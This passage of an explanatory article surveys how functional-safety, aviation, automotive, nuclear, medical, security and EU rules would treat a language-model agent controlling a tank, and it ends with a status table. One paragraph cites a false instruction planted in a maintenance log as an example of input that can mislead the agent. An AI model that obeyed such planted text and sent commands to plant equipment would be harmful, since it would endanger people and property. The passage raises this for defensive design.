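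The tank's write tool is different because it acts while the plant is running. IEC 61508 calls software that can directly influence a safety system during operation an "on-line support tool" and treats it as part of the safety system. A write tool that could move the trip point or take the trip out of service would fall under this rule, and the agent should not have one. If the agent's write tool can reach only the inlet valve and the trip works independently, the tool can remain ordinary control software.

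Tool qualification can support claims about the compiler that built the write tool and the programs that tested it. It also encourages engineers to record what a tool is for, list its known faults and keep its version fixed. It cannot show that opening the valve to 60 per cent is safe right now. Engineers can test a compiler's output for weeks before anyone uses it, but an agent's command reaches the valve within seconds. An owner who is offered a "qualified" tool for an agent should therefore ask what use the qualification covers.

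### Aircraft

DO-178C grades aircraft software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where one would have no effect on safety. At the higher levels, developers have to trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests cover it thoroughly. They can do this for the program that runs a language model, but not for the model's billions of learned parameters, which don't correspond to individual requirements. A language model therefore has no practical route to approval at those levels.

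SAE and EUROCAE, two aviation standards bodies, have been preparing a standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Egawa and Mariani listed the standard in 2022, and it was still a draft in 2025. Its planned first issue covers models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. General-purpose language models fall outside this scope because they learn mainly by predicting text and are often then trained on rewards.

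The European aviation regulator, EASA, sorts AI into three levels. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI works with a person as part of a team, and level 3 AI has much greater autonomy. EASA's 2024 concept paper gives guidance for the first two levels, and in November 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI. An agent that advises or acts under a pilot's close supervision resembles levels 1 and 2, while one that acts alone would be closer to level 3.

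ASTM F3269, the aircraft standard on runtime assurance, instead allows an untrusted component behind a monitor. In principle, that component could be a language model, provided the regulator accepts the standard for the aircraft in question.

### Road vehicles

ISO 21448 covers hazards in cars that arise when nothing has broken but a function is inadequate for its situation, such as when a camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. The same idea applies to an agent that uses every tool correctly but fills the tank just before a delivery. TR 5469 names ISO 21448, which has an annex on machine learning, as one of the few safety standards with material on AI.

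ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI components throughout their development and use. UL 4600 requires the developer of an autonomous vehicle to produce a safety case that addresses a list of topics. Neither standard bans any type of model, but the developer has to support each claim about the model. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of the wider field, lists a general specification on verifying and validating AI systems as still under development. A developer who wants to use a language model therefore has plenty of guidance on what to argue, but still has to find strong enough evidence.

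### Nuclear and medical equipment

US nuclear rules incorporate IEEE 603, a standard that requires a reactor's safety systems to be independent of its other systems, including those that control it. The rules also allow only licensed operators to manipulate controls that directly affect the reactor's power. Conventional automatic controllers already operate under these rules, but an agent that chose its own power setpoints would raise the question of who is manipulating the controls. In its 2023 strategic plan for AI, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes uses ranging from giving people insight to making decisions without them, and expects more autonomous uses to need more scrutiny. An agent that searches maintenance records is therefore much easier to justify than one that moves control rods.

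Medical regulators classify devices by risk. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025) lists three classes in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, and four in Canada, Japan and South Korea. The class depends on the use, so a language model has no class until a manufacturer says what it is for. Under EU rules, a device that measures a patient's condition and automatically adjusts the treatment is generally in the highest class. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has guidance for such devices that includes fallback modes. The FDA also lets manufacturers seek advance approval for planned changes to an AI model if they specify the changes and how they will test them. Replacing one general-purpose language model with another would be hard to describe that precisely.

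### Security standards and MCP

IEC 62443 divides an industrial network into zones, groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, the controlled connections between them. The tank's language model, write tool and trip should each be in a separate zone. One conduit would carry requests from the model to the write tool, and none would carry commands from either of them to the trip. The standard also sets four security levels, unrelated to SILs, based on the skill and resources of the attacker that a zone has to resist.

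Process safety rules have started to cover such attacks. Marszal notes that IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment of the safety system since 2016. TR 5469 separates attacks that break ordinary software from inputs that make an AI model produce a wrong answer while the software works normally. It refers engineers to existing security standards, including IEC 62443, for the first kind, but warns that they are not enough for the second. A false instruction in a maintenance log is an attack of the second kind. A conduit that lets the log through also lets the instruction through, so the write tool still has to check every command.

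NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and applies to AI in general. It organises the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, as *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* explains. In February 2026, NIST also launched an initiative on agent standards, which covers how agents work with other systems, how to secure them and how to identify them. The initiative could help a write tool confirm which agent sent a request and on whose authority, but it does not set a failure rate for the tank or specify when the valve should close.

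MCP is not a safety standard either, because it covers the format of tool calls and not whether a command is safe.

### European law

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure could endanger people or property. An agent that replaced the trip on a waterworks tank would clearly qualify.

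An agent that only chooses setpoints is less clearly a safety component. Its failure could endanger people, which fits the definition, but the Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as protecting the infrastructure without being necessary for it to function. An agent that runs the ordinary controls may not fit that description. A tank at a private chemical works is not on the infrastructure list, although the Act can also apply to AI in regulated products.

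Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, document the system, keep logs and design for human oversight. They must also show suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For oversight, the Act requires that people can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. They do not have to approve every command. For the tank, a stop button must therefore shut the inlet. Providers can carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most critical infrastructure uses.

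These duties were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Supporting standards were also late. *Navigating the EU AI Act* lists some that were still being drafted or awaiting approval in 2025.

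The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, before either of those dates. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A model that keeps learning on the machine clearly fits this wording, but lawyers could dispute whether it covers one that stopped learning before delivery. An agent that only chooses production settings, behind a conventional safety function, should fall outside this requirement, though the manufacturer still has to show that the whole machine is safe.

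### Where each standard and law stands

The table gives the latest known edition or stage of each document. "Possible" means that the document could allow a language model if the owner or developer can justify using one, not that anyone has approved one.

| Standard or law | What it covers | Language model in the control role | Language model in the safety role | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
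| IEC 61508 | Functional safety in general | Possible behind separate protection | No established route | 2010 edition; next expected in early 2027 |
| IEC 61511 | Process plants | Possible, with little safety credit | Would have to meet a SIL | 2016 edition |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety | Level C or D; no known methods for Class III at level C | No known methods for Class III | Published January 2024; sets no requirements |
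| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements, guidance and examples for AI in functional safety | Not settled | Not settled | In development; Part 3 was a committee draft in April 2026 |
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | No practical route at the higher levels | No practical route | Published 2011 |
| DO-330 | Tools for building and checking software | Does not apply | Does not apply | Published 2011 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Machine learning in aviation | Outside the planned first issue | Outside the planned first issue | Still a draft in 2025 |
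| EASA proposals | Trustworthy AI in aviation | Possible for assistance and teamwork, if the type of model is in scope | No specific route | Proposed November 2025 |
| ASTM F3269 | Runtime assurance for aircraft | Possible behind a trusted monitor | The monitor and recovery function provide the safety | 2021 edition |
| ISO 21448 | Inadequate functions in road vehicles | Possible with evidence | Possible with evidence | Published 2022 |
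| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Possible with evidence | Possible with evidence | Published December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous vehicles | Possible with a safety case | Possible with a safety case | Third edition, 2023 |
| US nuclear rules | Reactors | Uncertain; licensed operators must handle the main controls | No specific route; strict independence rules | In force; NRC still working on AI |
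| Medical device rules | Devices, classed by risk | Possible with approval for the stated use | Possible in principle, with strong evidence | In force |
| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial systems | Possible within controlled zones | Does not decide | In use, in several parts |
| NIST framework and agent initiative | AI risks; agent security and identity | Does not decide | Does not decide | Voluntary; agent work continuing |
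| MCP | Format for calling tools | Does not decide | Does not decide | Revision of 28 July 2026 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI, among other uses | Possible; high-risk if the agent counts as a safety component | Possible, with high-risk duties | High-risk duties start December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines and their safety components | Possible if the whole machine is safe | Independent assessment if self-evolving | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
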